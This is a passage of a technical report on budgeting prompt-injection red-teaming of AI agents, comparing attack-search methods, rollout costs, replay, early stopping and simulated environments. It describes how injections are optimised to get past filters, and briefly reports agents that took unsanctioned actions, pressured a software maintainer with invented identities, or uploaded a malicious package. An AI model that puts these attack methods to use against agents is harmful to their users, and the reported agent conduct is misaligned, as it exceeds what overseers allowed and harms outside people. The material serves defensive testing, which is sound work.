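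On AgentDojo, Wang, Siu and colleagues generated three new templates in each of ten rounds and tested each on a random quarter of the tasks. If that means a quarter of the 142 training cases, the search took

$$3 \times 10 \times \frac{142}{4} = 1{,}065 \text{ rollouts}$$

If they sampled a quarter of the user tasks and, separately, a quarter of the attacker's goals, they tested each template on only about a sixteenth of the cases, and the total was closer to 270 rollouts. Testing the starting templates would add to either figure. In a second experiment, on web agents, they generated ten templates in each of ten rounds. Testing every template on all 99 training cases would take 9,900 rollouts.

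With OpenAI's o3-mini as the target, AgentDojo's own handwritten attacks succeeded on 38% of the training cases. AgentVigil's starting templates reached 63%, and the search raised this to 71%, so three quarters of the improvement came from better starting templates. On the web tasks, with GPT-4o as the target, success rose from 36% to 54% with the starting templates and to 70% after the search, so the search contributed about half of the improvement. A tester with very few rollouts may do better to use them on good existing attacks than on a search, as the next section discusses.

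### Refinement by a language model

Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo makes very few attempts and has a strong language model reason about each one. For each attacker goal and insertion point, it first tests some existing injections and ranks them on a leaderboard by the number of user requests on which they succeed. Then it repeats the following steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the top five entries, reasons about why they succeeded or failed and what kind of defence is probably active, and recommends a direction.
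2. The same model writes one new injection. This is usually a controlled change to an existing entry or a combination of two, and the model has to switch strategy if recent changes have stopped helping.
3. The tester runs the new injection on each user request that leads the agent to the planted text, and adds the result to the leaderboard.

After six rounds, the method returns the best of the new injections. In the banking tasks, nine attacker goals and 16 user tasks make 144 cases, so six rounds need 864 rollouts. Over the three groups of AgentDojo tasks in the main experiment, the search needs

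$$6 \times 389 = 2{,}334 \text{ rollouts}$$

This leaves out the tests of the starting injections, which came from three sources. Testing one injection from each source for every goal would add 1,167 rollouts, increasing the total by half.

AutoDojo seems to depend less on the attacker model than universal TAP does. Against GPT-4o-mini with the PIGuard filter, its ASR was 28.0% when the attacker was Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26.2% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 24.9% for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of one or two points mean little.

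The next table compares all the methods on the same scale. For RL-Hammer and PISmith, it lists rollouts per training case, because the trained attacker can write injections for new cases without further search.

| Method | Family | Target calls per case | What one call involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient search | 204,800 | One pass through the model |
| RL-Hammer, released configuration | Reinforcement learning | 640 | A rollout |
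| AutoInject | Reinforcement learning | up to 260 | A rollout |
| PISmith | Reinforcement learning | 160 | A rollout |
| TAP, single-task | Tree search | up to 105 | The agent's first response |
| AgentVigil, on AgentDojo | Tree search | 2 to 8 | A rollout |
| AutoDojo | Refinement | 6 | A rollout |

With the 600 rollouts from the earlier example, a tester could run AutoDojo's six rounds on 100 cases, not counting the starting injections. The same budget would cover only two cases with AutoInject, and if spent on PISmith, it would cover just over 1% of the training schedule. AgentVigil would also fit within the budget, but it would produce a few general templates rather than an injection for each goal, as AutoDojo does.

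### Results at equal rollout budgets

A method that needs few rollouts isn't useful if it finds few successful attacks. Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four earlier attacks, giving each the number of rollouts that AutoDojo uses in six rounds. This budget limited the training rollouts for RL-Hammer and PISmith and set the number of search rounds for AgentVigil. The fourth attack, TopicAttack, writes a fake conversation that drifts from the user's task to the attacker's. It normally uses no feedback, so they gave it a feedback loop like AutoDojo's and reported the better of its results with and without the loop.

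The target was an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The table adds a column for AgentDojo's fixed injection, which needs only one rollout per case. Two of the defences are new here. DataFilter is a language model that removes injected instructions from tool results, and Progent limits the agent's tool calls to a policy based on the user's request.

| Defence | AgentDojo's fixed injection | Best of the four earlier attacks | AutoDojo |
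|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 23.1% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 18.1% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 5.1% | 7.7% |

AutoDojo beat the earlier attacks in all four rows. Across the ten defences in the study, it lost only against DRIFT, which checks the agent's actions against a plan. It tied with PISmith against ROPE, which blocks sensitive values that come from untrusted content.

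The fixed injection did better than AutoDojo against the undefended agent and slightly better under Progent. AutoDojo can score lower than its starting material because its rules require it to return a newly written injection even when an old one works better, whereas a real tester would keep the old one. On these figures, adaptive search was worth the extra rollouts against the two filters, which were trained to detect the usual wording, but added nothing against the undefended agent.

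The comparison favours AutoDojo in some ways. Its starting injections include outputs from TopicAttack and RL-Hammer, two of the attacks it is compared with. The shared budget covers only the six rounds, so it appears to leave out the rollouts used to train RL-Hammer and test the starting injections. The budget of 2,334 rollouts is also far below what the trained attackers normally use. It is about 5% of PISmith's published schedule, and an attacker stopped that early in training is bound to look weak.

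Ma and colleagues checked this by training both reinforcement-learning attackers on their published schedules. Both improved against nearly every defence, PISmith substantially, but AutoDojo was still the strongest attack against eight defences. PISmith did worse than AutoDojo against most defences despite having about 19 times as many rollouts. The two were still not fully matched, because PISmith's schedule trains it on AgentDojo's workspace tasks, while the comparison used banking, Slack and travel tasks, the same kinds AutoDojo searched on. The result is good evidence that a team with one system to test should start with refinement, but weaker evidence about how well a trained attacker does on tasks like those it has practised.

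Longer refinement brought small gains. Under PIGuard, ASR was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. The first two rounds used 778 rollouts and broke about 101 cases, or roughly eight rollouts per broken case. The next ten used 3,890 rollouts and broke about 19 more, or roughly 200 per broken case. Attacks on banking and Slack tasks had stopped improving by round six, while attacks on travel tasks made most of their gains after that. A tester could run two rounds on every case and then use the remaining rollouts on the groups of cases where ASR is still rising.

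GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is much easier to attack than current models. With no defence in place, AutoDojo broke about 204 of the 389 cases on it, or one for every 11 search rollouts. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it broke seven cases (1.8%), or one for every 333 rollouts. The search did help on Haiku, where the fixed injection broke only one case, but each broken case took 30 times as many rollouts as on GPT-4o-mini.

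Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with the four earlier attacks only on GPT-4o-mini, so nobody knows whether the ranking would hold on a newer target. It might not, since Chen and colleagues found that training made little difference on their easy target but doubled the success rate on the harder one. But PIMiner, which reasons at length between attempts, broke almost as many cases on Claude Haiku 5.5 as *AutoPI*'s lighter attacker, with about a seventh of the rollouts. This suggests that reasoning carefully about each attempt still saves rollouts on a resistant model.

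### GPT-Red: training and refinement together

The methods so far either train the attacker or let it refine an attack by reasoning about earlier results. OpenAI's GPT-Red, published in July 2026, does both at a far larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, to query the target through a tool.

GPT-Red writes a candidate attack to a file and passes the file's location to the tool. The tool puts the text at a fixed insertion point, runs the target and returns the trajectory, often with token probabilities and comments from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit part of the file and query again, which uses fewer tokens than rewriting the whole attack. It can also write code that generates many variants. Once it rates an attack as good enough or runs out of time, it submits one final attack, and only that attack earns a reward.

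GPT-Red and its targets learn against each other through self-play. Each round starts with an ordinary agent task, such as browsing or coding, and gives GPT-Red an insertion point and a goal. A check rejects invalid attacks, such as those that change something a real attacker couldn't reach. The target continues its task from the point where the final attack appears. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the target earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.

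In preliminary runs with one target, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues added many targets with different strengths, which encouraged it to look for each target's particular weakness. Attacks that an early version found against one target did not always work when they tried them on eight others, which is consistent with the targets having different weaknesses. For a tester who counts distinct findings, a variety of attacks matters as much as a high success rate.

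The whole run used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production GPT-5 models, which makes it the largest safety training run that any developer has published. OpenAI doesn't give the run's price or number of rollouts, so outsiders can't compare it with PISmith's 44,800 rollouts.

In the chat test described earlier, seeing each result helped an untrained attacker when the number of queries was held equal. This supports the design of the query tool, but the test did not involve GPT-Red.

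A second test used agent scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Without access to the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors. It did much better with the query tool, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 even at equal numbers of queries, so its training made each query more effective. It also tended to make more queries, which accounted for part of its overall lead.

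For the third test, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. Neither attacker had trained on these tasks. Each could choose which task to try next and apply what it learned on one task to the others, and the researchers ran each attacker three times. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones.

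This result measures successes against the attacker's tokens, not target rollouts, so an attacker that thinks briefly and queries often would look efficient even if its rollouts were expensive. The test shows that training helped GPT-Red get past the point where GPT-5.5 stalled, but a planner can't use it to estimate how many rollouts a trained attacker saves.

### When a trained attacker pays for itself

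Training is a fixed cost, so it makes sense only if the attacker saves enough in later tests. Suppose a test takes *n₀* attempts with an untrained attacker and *n₁* with a trained one that finds just as much. If training costs *K* and each attempt costs *c*, the number of tests needed to recover the cost is

$$m = \frac{K}{c\,(n_0 - n_1)}$$

PISmith uses 44,800 rollouts for training, while AutoDojo uses 2,334 for each test of 389 cases. In the best case, the trained attacker would need only one rollout per case, saving 1,945 rollouts per test. If training rollouts cost the same as any others, the attacker would have saved more rollouts than its training used by the end of the 24th test. If it needed three rollouts per case, this would take 39 tests. These figures leave out the GPUs that train the attacker.

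The two accounts of RL-Hammer's budget lead to very different decisions. Training would break even on queries after about two such tests if it took 3,900 queries, but after 38 if it took 72,960.

The formula also assumes that the trained attacker does as well as a fresh search, which is doubtful when the tasks change. Chen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer on banking tasks against GPT-5-nano, then tested it against the same model on eight task pairs from all four groups in AgentDojo. It succeeded only on the two banking pairs. A company that tests many similar banking agents might reuse such an attacker enough to justify training it, whereas a consultancy whose next client runs a coding agent might have to train it again.

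A trained attacker can also lose value when the target improves. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack imitates the target's own reasoning, and in chat tests GPT-5.1 resisted it 5.2% of the time, while GPT-5.6 resisted it 95.9% of the time. If an outside tester had trained an attacker that relied on this method, it would have lost most of its value against the new model. If the target changes every few months, this may happen before the tester has run the twenty-four tests needed to justify the training.

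OpenAI is unusually well placed to recover its costs because it has more uses for one attacker than most organisations do. It uses GPT-Red to train its models as well as to test them, and each new model is a harder target for training the next attacker. Wallace and colleagues also found uses for GPT-Red outside its training tasks, including an attack on a real vending-machine agent.

A smaller team can avoid most of the initial search and training by reusing existing attacks. For example, Ma and colleagues released the injections that AutoDojo had already optimised against various models and defences. Trying one of those on a new agent takes one rollout per case and no training, so even a success rate of a few percent would require fewer rollouts per broken case than the 333 that a fresh search needed on Claude Haiku 4.5.

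## Running fewer and shorter rollouts

The budgets in the last section count a full run of the task for every attempt, but much of that work is repeated. An attack on the bill-paying assistant can't affect anything until the agent opens the message, yet each rollout repeats the steps that lead there. Some rollouts continue long after their outcome is clear, and others test attacks that could never work on the target. A tester can skip much of this work, but any shortcut can also make them miss an attack that would have worked.

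### Replaying the steps before the attack

Prefix replay runs the early steps once and reuses them. For an attack planted in an email, it works like this:

1. Run the agent on the user's task with harmless text at the insertion point, and record every model response, tool call and tool result.
2. Find the first tool call whose result the attacker can change, and save the state of the agent and its environment just before that call runs.
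3. Restore the saved state and put a candidate attack at the insertion point.
4. Let the tool call run, so that the new text reaches the agent through the usual software and any filters, and let the agent continue to the end.
5. Judge the outcome and go back to step 3 with the next candidate.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, used replay on AgentDojo to find when an agent decides to follow an injection. They repeated the recorded tool calls up to the point where the model receives the injected text, and checked that the rebuilt prompt matched the logged one byte for byte. Then they ran the rest of the task four or eight times from each saved state. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models. They used the same injection in every run, whereas an attack search would change it before each one.

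Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the agent reads the attack after step 30. A hundred full attempts take 5,000 steps. With replay, the first 30 steps run once and the last 20 run a hundred times:

$$30 + 100 \times 20 = 2{,}030 \text{ steps}$$

That is 59% fewer steps, but the cost falls by less because later calls send a longer history. In the earlier cost model, where a run starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step, the first 30 steps use 1.02 million input tokens and the last 20 use 1.68 million. Without caching, a hundred full attempts use 270 million input tokens and the replayed version uses 169 million, a saving of about 37%.

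The saving depends heavily on where the agent meets the attack. The table gives it for 100 attempts on the same 50-step task.

| Agent reads the attack after | Steps saved | Uncached input tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 20% | 5% |
| Step 20 | 40% | 18% |
| Step 30 | 59% | 37% |
| Step 40 | 79% | 65% |

With prompt caching, the saving also depends on how quickly the attempts follow one another. If the provider still has the 30-step history in its cache, the input for each attempt costs about $0.62 instead of $1.09, or 43% less. If the cache expires between attempts, the provider charges full price for the whole history once per attempt, and the saving drops to 28%. It therefore makes sense to test all the candidates for one saved state in a single batch.

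The attacker and the judge may still read the whole trajectory, so their costs stay the same. If the cache is warm and environment time falls in proportion to the number of steps, the earlier $2.15 attempt would cost about $1.44. The budget for 600 full attempts would then cover nearly 900 replayed ones.

### What to save, and how replay fails

Resuming a run partway through requires restoring the environment as well as the conversation, because the agent's actions have changed both. If the agent archived a message at step 12, that message must still be in the archive when the run resumes. One way is to repeat the recorded tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment, as Jia and colleagues did, which takes machine time but no model tokens. Another is to save the machine itself. *TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved a coding agent's Docker workspace (an isolated copy of its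 files and software) along with the conversation, then ran three different continuations from the same point. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) also restored coding runs partway through, to test whether they could be finished by base models, which have completed pretraining but not the later training that prepares a model to work as an agent.

A third way is to give the agent recorded results without running the tools. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records each model call, tool call and routing decision, with its input, output and details such as the model version and sampling settings. The developer then chooses which calls return their recorded output and which run live. Chronicle matches calls by name and count, so the third call to a tool gets that tool's third recorded result. If the agent makes more or fewer calls to a recorded tool than in the recording,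 the replay stops with an error, but it doesn't detect when the same calls happen in a different order.

A recorded result is reliable only if the recorded input fully determines it, which is not the case for a tool that reads a clock or a database. If a tester records the first 30 steps on Monday and resumes on Friday, the recorded results might show a bill as due tomorrow while a live calendar call shows it as overdue. This mismatch may change the agent's behavior in ways unrelated to the attack. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) guards against such mismatches by comparing every replayed call, its arguments, its result and the final files with the original run. It corrects for file timestamps that would differ anyway but keeps the modification times that matter to the task.

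Remote services are harder to restore. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repair or Resample?* that replaying a stored success message for a write does not recreate what the agent wrote. If the agent added a payee at step 20 and the replay only returns the stored confirmation, a payment to that payee at step 35 will fail, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the agent resisted the attack. The tester can avoid this by choosing a prefix with no writes that later steps need, resetting the service and repeating the write, or restoring a checkpoint of the service.

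Even a simple read can return a different result when replayed. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia responded normally in the original run but returned a "too many requests" error in the replay. A search that restores the same state hundreds of times could easily hit such rate limits.

Luan and colleagues also measured how much replay helps to reproduce a known failure, using 536 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents share a task. Rerunning the whole task reproduced the original failure in 68% of attempts, while replaying the recording up to the failing step and then continuing live reproduced it in 81%. Every replayed prefix matched its recording exactly, so the remaining differences came from the live part and from errors by the model that judged the outcomes. The benefit was larger when replay covered more of the run, rising from about 10 percentage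 points with two or three recorded events to 26 points with nine or more.

Replay also assumes that the candidate can't change the earlier steps. In the bill example, the agent sees a list of messages before it opens one. If the candidates differ only in the message body, the tester can save the state after the list appears. If their subject lines also differ, the agent might open a different message, so the tester has to save the state before the search. Replaying from a later point would miss attacks that work by getting the agent to open the message.

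For the same reason, a success rate from replay applies only to runs in which the agent reaches the planted text. If the agent opens the message in 70% of ordinary runs and the attack then succeeds in 20% of replays, the real success rate is about 14%. The tester can estimate how often the agent opens the message by recording several clean runs. Recording five runs instead of one adds only 120 steps to the 2,030 and spreads the candidates over different histories. Any attack that works in replay still needs at least one full rollout before it counts as a finding.

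Recordings can also be used after the search to check a fix. One of Chronicle's six test incidents is a payment to a substituted account, much like the bill attack. Once a developer adds an account check, Chronicle can run the new code on the recorded payment request to test whether the check blocks it. Its tests produced the correct result in all six incidents. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the fixed code, and the tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. However, the incidents are only three steps long and use simulated models. Each recording also covers only one input, so the tester still needs new attempts to see whether a reworded attack gets past the fix.

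### Stopping a run early

A run can stop as soon as the attack has irreversibly succeeded. If the attack aims to trigger a payment, for example, a judge written as code can check the environment after every tool call and end the run once the money has moved. This is safe unless the tester also wants to know whether the agent finishes the user's task or reports the payment. But stopping on success saves little against a resistant target. At a 5% success rate, only one run in twenty would end this way, so most of the savings would come from recognising failures early.

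Shi and colleagues developed EarlyEval to predict outcomes on ordinary agent tasks. In one of their examples, a coding agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 but kept testing until step 45. After each step, EarlyEval uses two small classifiers to score the partial run, one for signs of success and the other for signs of failure. Their inputs include the number of edits, repeated actions, error messages and the text of recent tool results. If either classifier's confidence reaches a set threshold, EarlyEval stops the run and records that classifier's prediction as the result.

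Shi and colleagues trained the classifiers on more than 21,000 completed trajectories from three sets of tasks: software repair, command-line work and general tool use. They tested each agent with classifiers trained only on other agents' runs. The recommended settings saved 13% to 26% of the steps, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were correct. The lowest saving came from using the failure classifier alone on the command-line tasks. The table shows results with both classifiers.

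| Tasks | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.75 | 63% | 82% | 4.1 points |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar model | 0.90 | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar agent software | 0.85 | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon | 0.90 | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |

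Stopping early reduced input tokens more than it reduced steps, because it removed the last and longest calls. Failure was easier to predict than success. On Toolathlon, the success classifier was almost never confident enough to stop a run, while 97% of the failure classifier's stops were correct.

EarlyEval predicts whether an agent will complete its own task. Nobody appears to have tested it on predicting whether an attack will succeed, and its results may not carry over. EarlyEval needs many completed runs on the same tasks, which a team testing a new agent won't have. Accuracy is also much less informative when successes are rare. If 30 of 600 attempts would succeed, a rule that always predicts failure is 95% accurate but misses all 30. A more useful measure is the share of attempts that would have succeeded but that the rule would stop early.

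The closest evidence on attacks comes from one small model, Qwen3-4B. Stopping every run that Hofer and colleagues' first-response judge marked as a failure would not have lost any successes. This may not hold for a model that reasons at length, because the outcome may be determined later in the run.

Jia and colleagues measured how much of the outcome is settled once the agent has read the injection. They ran each saved state several times and calculated how much of the variation in outcomes came from differences between the states. This share would be 100% if repeated runs from the same state always ended the same way. For Qwen3-8B, another small open model, it was 91% with reasoning turned off and 62% with it on. On banking tasks, the first half of the reasoning settled about 55% of the remaining variation.

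Jia and colleagues also asked other models to read the partial reasoning and predict whether the agent would comply. The two weaker predictors fell clearly short of the best achievable accuracy in all 15 comparisons, while three stronger ones did so in only 3 of 18. A strong model can therefore probably recognise some failures early, although running it adds cost. The predictors were designed to catch attacks on deployed agents, and the study did not measure how many steps they would save in a test.

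Stopping a rollout at the first sign of refusal can miss successful attacks, because the agent may still comply later. In the Qwen3-8B runs without reasoning where the agent eventually complied, it took the malicious action in a later step than the one in which it read the injection in 71% of banking runs and 34% of Slack runs. A rule that gave up after one harmless action would have discarded these successes. An explicit refusal is stronger evidence of failure than a harmless action, but the agent may read the planted text again while finishing the user's task.

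*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) calls this pattern delayed execution, in which the agent reads the injection, continues with the user's task for one or more steps, and then acts for the attacker. A simple classifier based on surface features caught 88% of the attacks that took over the rest of the run, but only 23% of the delayed ones. A language model wrote these trajectories to set patterns, so the numbers suggest that delayed attacks are hard to spot but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

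A stopping rule can also end a rollout too early because the agent looks unproductive. Nian and colleagues mapped the situations in which agents tended to fail at ordinary tasks, and human annotators judged 36% of those situations to be exploration rather than dead ends.

A tester can check a stopping rule by letting a random tenth of the stopped runs continue to the end. Suppose the rule stops 500 runs, 50 of them continue, and one succeeds. The other 450 would probably have produced about nine more successes, although a single success gives only a rough estimate. If that is too many to lose, the rule should stop runs later.

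### Deciding what to test next

Testers can avoid some rollouts altogether. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent's open-source tool AI-Infra-Guard limits the cost of testing a deployed agent through conversation. The tool first asks what the agent can do. If the agent seems to lack a capability an attack needs, such as a tool for fetching documents, AI-Infra-Guard sends at most one simple probe and moves on. Otherwise it starts with direct requests and tries more elaborate attacks only after a refusal. It stops looking for a given type of weakness once it confirms one instance, and its report includes the number of exchanges as a measure of cost.

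Yang and colleagues don't measure how much these rules save, but results from other studies support starting with simple attacks. In Damianakis and Psounis's test of Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, AgentDojo's pre-written injection needed far fewer rollouts per success than the adaptive search that followed. Checking capabilities first is also sensible, since an assistant without a payment tool can't send money. The single probe adds little to the query count and helps guard against an agent that describes its own tools incorrectly.

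Stopping after one confirmed success can save many attempts on weak targets. In Anthropic's test of Claude Fable 5.1, the attacker made 6,200 attempts in the 31 scenarios it broke, and about 740 succeeded. If the successes had been evenly spread, the first one in each scenario would have come after about eight attempts, for a total of about 260. The real number would be higher because some scenarios were probably much harder than others, but it would still be far below 6,200.

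A tester who stops after the first successful attack learns which scenarios the attacker can break but not how often each attack works. A broad stopping rule can also hide a second weakness. For example, an assistant might accept changed payment details from both an email and an attached invoice, but a tester who stops after the email succeeds never tries the invoice. Applying the rule separately to each insertion point and attacker goal is safer.

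Many teams will have a library of existing attacks, such as the injections that Ma and colleagues released, and too few rollouts to try them all. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies how to order such a library. The experiments used 30 known jailbreaks and allowed up to five attempts per harmful request, stopping at the first success. They compared four ways of choosing the order:

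- by each attack's past success rate on a separate set of 50 requests;
- by a language model that sees those rates along with descriptions of the attacks, the target and the request;
- by Thompson sampling, which starts from the past rates and updates them after each request;
- by the language model's ranking, adjusted for results on earlier requests.

Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible success rates for each attack. Before each request, it draws a random value from each range and tries the attacks in order of those values, starting with the highest. An attack with few results has a wide range, so its value is sometimes high and it still gets tried. AgentVigil's selection rule has a similar purpose but uses a fixed bonus instead of a random draw.

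In this study, an attack with a past success rate of *p* started with 5*p* + 1 notional successes and 5(1 − *p*) + 1 notional failures. An attack with a past success rate of 40% therefore started with 3 successes and 4 failures, an average of 43%, and one with a rate of 20% started with 2 and 5, an average of 29%. Four failures in a row would lower the first attack's average to 27%, just below the second's, so past results guide the search at first but a few failures can outweigh them.

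The table shows results on GPT-5.2 with and without three defences. Backtranslation tries to reconstruct the intent behind a request, SmoothLLM checks whether the model responds consistently to altered copies of the prompt, and Llama Guard is a classifier that screens for harmful content. Each cell gives the share of requests on which the first attempt succeeded, followed by the share on which at least one of five attempts succeeded.

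| Defence | Past success rates | Language model | Thompson sampling | Language model with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% / 77% | 39% / 79% | 43% / 78% | 44% / 80% |
| Backtranslation | 12% / 62% | 31% / 67% | 25% / 62% | 39% / 67% |
| SmoothLLM | 27% / 51% | 27% / 54% | 26% / 55% | 28% / 55% |
| Llama Guard | 3% / 19% | 5% / 28% | 5% / 25% | 14% / 35% |

Without a defence, choosing attacks by their past success rates worked almost as well as any other method over five attempts. Those rates became misleading when the defence changed which attacks worked. Under Llama Guard, the attack with the best past record fell out of the top ten, and the one previously ranked seventh became the strongest. Feedback helped most when the rankings changed like this, so a team that has just added a filter should give less weight to old results.

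The order based on past rates still did much better than a random order. With no defence in place, it succeeded on 77% of requests within five attempts, compared with 19% for the random order. Thompson sampling without the past rates reached 64%, because it could learn from one request to the next. An agent test with only a few dozen cases would allow less of this learning, so the results of earlier tests are worth keeping.

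All of this concerns jailbreaks, and nobody knows whether the same ranking would hold for injections against agents. For each jailbreak request, the language model used about 11,900 tokens to order the attacks, while the attacks themselves used only about 2,400 to 3,400. The same overhead would hardly matter in a 50-step rollout that reads 2.7 million tokens, and even a small improvement in the order would save more tokens than the ordering used.

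### New candidates or repeats

When an attack succeeds once, the tester has to decide whether to run it again or try something new. Suppose the tester has a budget of 600 rollouts and an attacker that can write as many candidate attacks as needed. One candidate in twenty is strong and succeeds 30% of the time, and the rest are weak and succeed 2% of the time.

If the tester runs 600 candidates once each, about 20 will succeed, but only nine of those will be strong. The others are weak candidates that succeeded by chance. The tester could instead require two successes in six runs, and spend the budget either on running every candidate six times or on running each candidate once and giving five more runs only to those that succeed.

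| Plan | Candidates tried | Strong candidates confirmed | Weak candidates confirmed by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six runs for every candidate | 100 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| One run each, then five repeats of each success | 513 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

The second plan confirms more than twice as many strong candidates because only about 87 of its rollouts are repeats. It also discards 70% of the strong candidates after one failure, which is acceptable only because new ones are easy to write. If the attacker has just 100 different ideas, the tester should also repeat the failures, starting with those whose trajectories came closest to success. If the target is so resistant that strong candidates work only one time in twenty, each promising candidate needs more than five repeats, because five would confirm fewer than a quarter of the strong candidates that pass the first run.

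The right number of repeats also depends on how variable the agent is. Jia and colleagues found that two runs of the same case agreed 90% to 99% of the time with reasoning off, but only 65% to 94% with it on. On three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on needed between 3 and 11 runs per case for the majority result to be right 90% of the time. Most current agents reason before they act, so testers should run a few cases several times in a pilot before choosing the number of repeats.

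With prefix replay, these repeats take less compute, and the attacker doesn't have to write anything new. But repeats from one saved state share the same history, so an attack that succeeds five times there may depend on something specific to that run. The tester should spread the repeats over several recorded prefixes and keep a few full rollouts for the candidates that still succeed. In the second plan, three full rollouts for each of the seven or so confirmed candidates would take about 22 rollouts, less than 4% of the budget.

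## Replacing the live environment with a simulated one

Even a short rollout needs an environment to run in. The bill-paying assistant needs an inbox to search and a bank to send money through, and a search for attacks may need hundreds of fresh copies of both. Testers therefore usually replace the real services with simulated ones, which are easier to reset and can't harm anyone. The results are less accurate, because an attack may work in the simulation but fail on the real system, or the reverse.

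### Why testers avoid live systems

Each attempt has to start from the same state. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether a result comes from the new attack or from something an earlier run left behind. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), a study of injections against reasoning agents, used 1,200 runs, with 50 for each combination of two tasks, two models and six versions of the injection. Every run had its own new container, an isolated computing environment that can be deleted afterwards. A live mailbox can't be reset this way, so the tester would have to restore archived messages and reverse payments after every run. The provider's rate limits would probably stop the test long before it reached 1,200 runs.

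*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that some actions taken through tools connected to live systems can't be reversed. This matters more in an attack test than in an ordinary one, because an attack succeeds when the agent does something harmful. On a live system, each successful attack on the bill-paying assistant would send away real money, and each successful data-theft attack would leak somebody's real records.

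An agent can also affect people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 times with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm. Nobody had planted an injection in these runs, but a test that deliberately diverts agents carries a similar risk.

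A simulation removes this risk only if it cannot reach outside systems. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models had been told they had no internet access but had it because of a misconfiguration. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this year's incidents was a lack of monitoring. Testers should block outgoing connections and monitor the runs as they happen.

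### Four kinds of substitute

The simplest substitute is a set of coded mock tools, as in AgentDojo. Each tool is a short program that reads or changes a made-up inbox or bank account, and it costs almost nothing to run. The tools record payments and sent messages, so AgentDojo is not entirely static, although Chen, Liu and colleagues call it that because its injections sit in hardcoded tool outputs. A mock inbox still leaves out much of what a real one contains, such as long threads, attachments and odd error messages.

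Error messages, for example, affect an agent's next step. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked coded copies of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, against 50 recorded interactions with the real ones, half of which were failures. For each recording, the researchers inferred the real app's state and loaded it into the copy, so that any difference came from the tool's behaviour. On two measures of text similarity, the copies scored roughly three times as high as a baseline simulator, which returned generic errors instead of the server's specific codes. A team can run the same check with its own logs before it runs any attacks.

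DTap has working replicas of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Each replica has a database and a user interface, and its tools have the same names, inputs and output formats as the originals. A tester can reset a replica to any saved state and run many copies in parallel. The platform and its 6,682 tasks took about 16,000 hours of expert work over 20 months and $120,000 in model fees. Spread over 50 services, the work comes to 320 hours each, although this includes writing and checking the tasks. At $50 an hour, the total labour would cost $800,000. The platform is open source, so a tester whose agent uses Gmail can avoid most of this cost, but a company will still have to build replicas of its internal tools.

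A language model can imitate tools so that nobody has to build them. It reads the tool's description and the agent's call, then writes a plausible result. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2024, used this method to look for risky behaviour in agents. According to *CM2* (2026), imitation has since become the dominant approach in training agents to use tools, because real interfaces take so much engineering to maintain. But *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 31.2% of the failures ToolEmu flagged were false positives. The imitating model can also contradict earlier events, for example by showing a balance that ignores a previous payment. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests for such errors one step at a time. The model receives a state and an action and predicts the new state and the tool's reply, which a program then checks.

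A learned world model is trained to predict the environment's next state, such as the next web page or the output of a command. *False Prophets* (2026) describes world models as less reliable than virtual machines but much more flexible, because they can respond to situations nobody has programmed. This flexibility makes them attractive for attack searches that move between many websites.

| Substitute | Main cost | Typical error |
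|---|---|---|
| Coded mock tools | Some programming for each tool | Leaves out features and content of the real service |
| Working replicas | Months of building, then cheap resets | Differs from the service in details or after an update |
| Tools imitated by a language model | Model fees at every step | Invents results or forgets earlier actions |
| Learned world model | Training or obtaining the model, then GPU time at every step | Shows pages that the real site would not produce |

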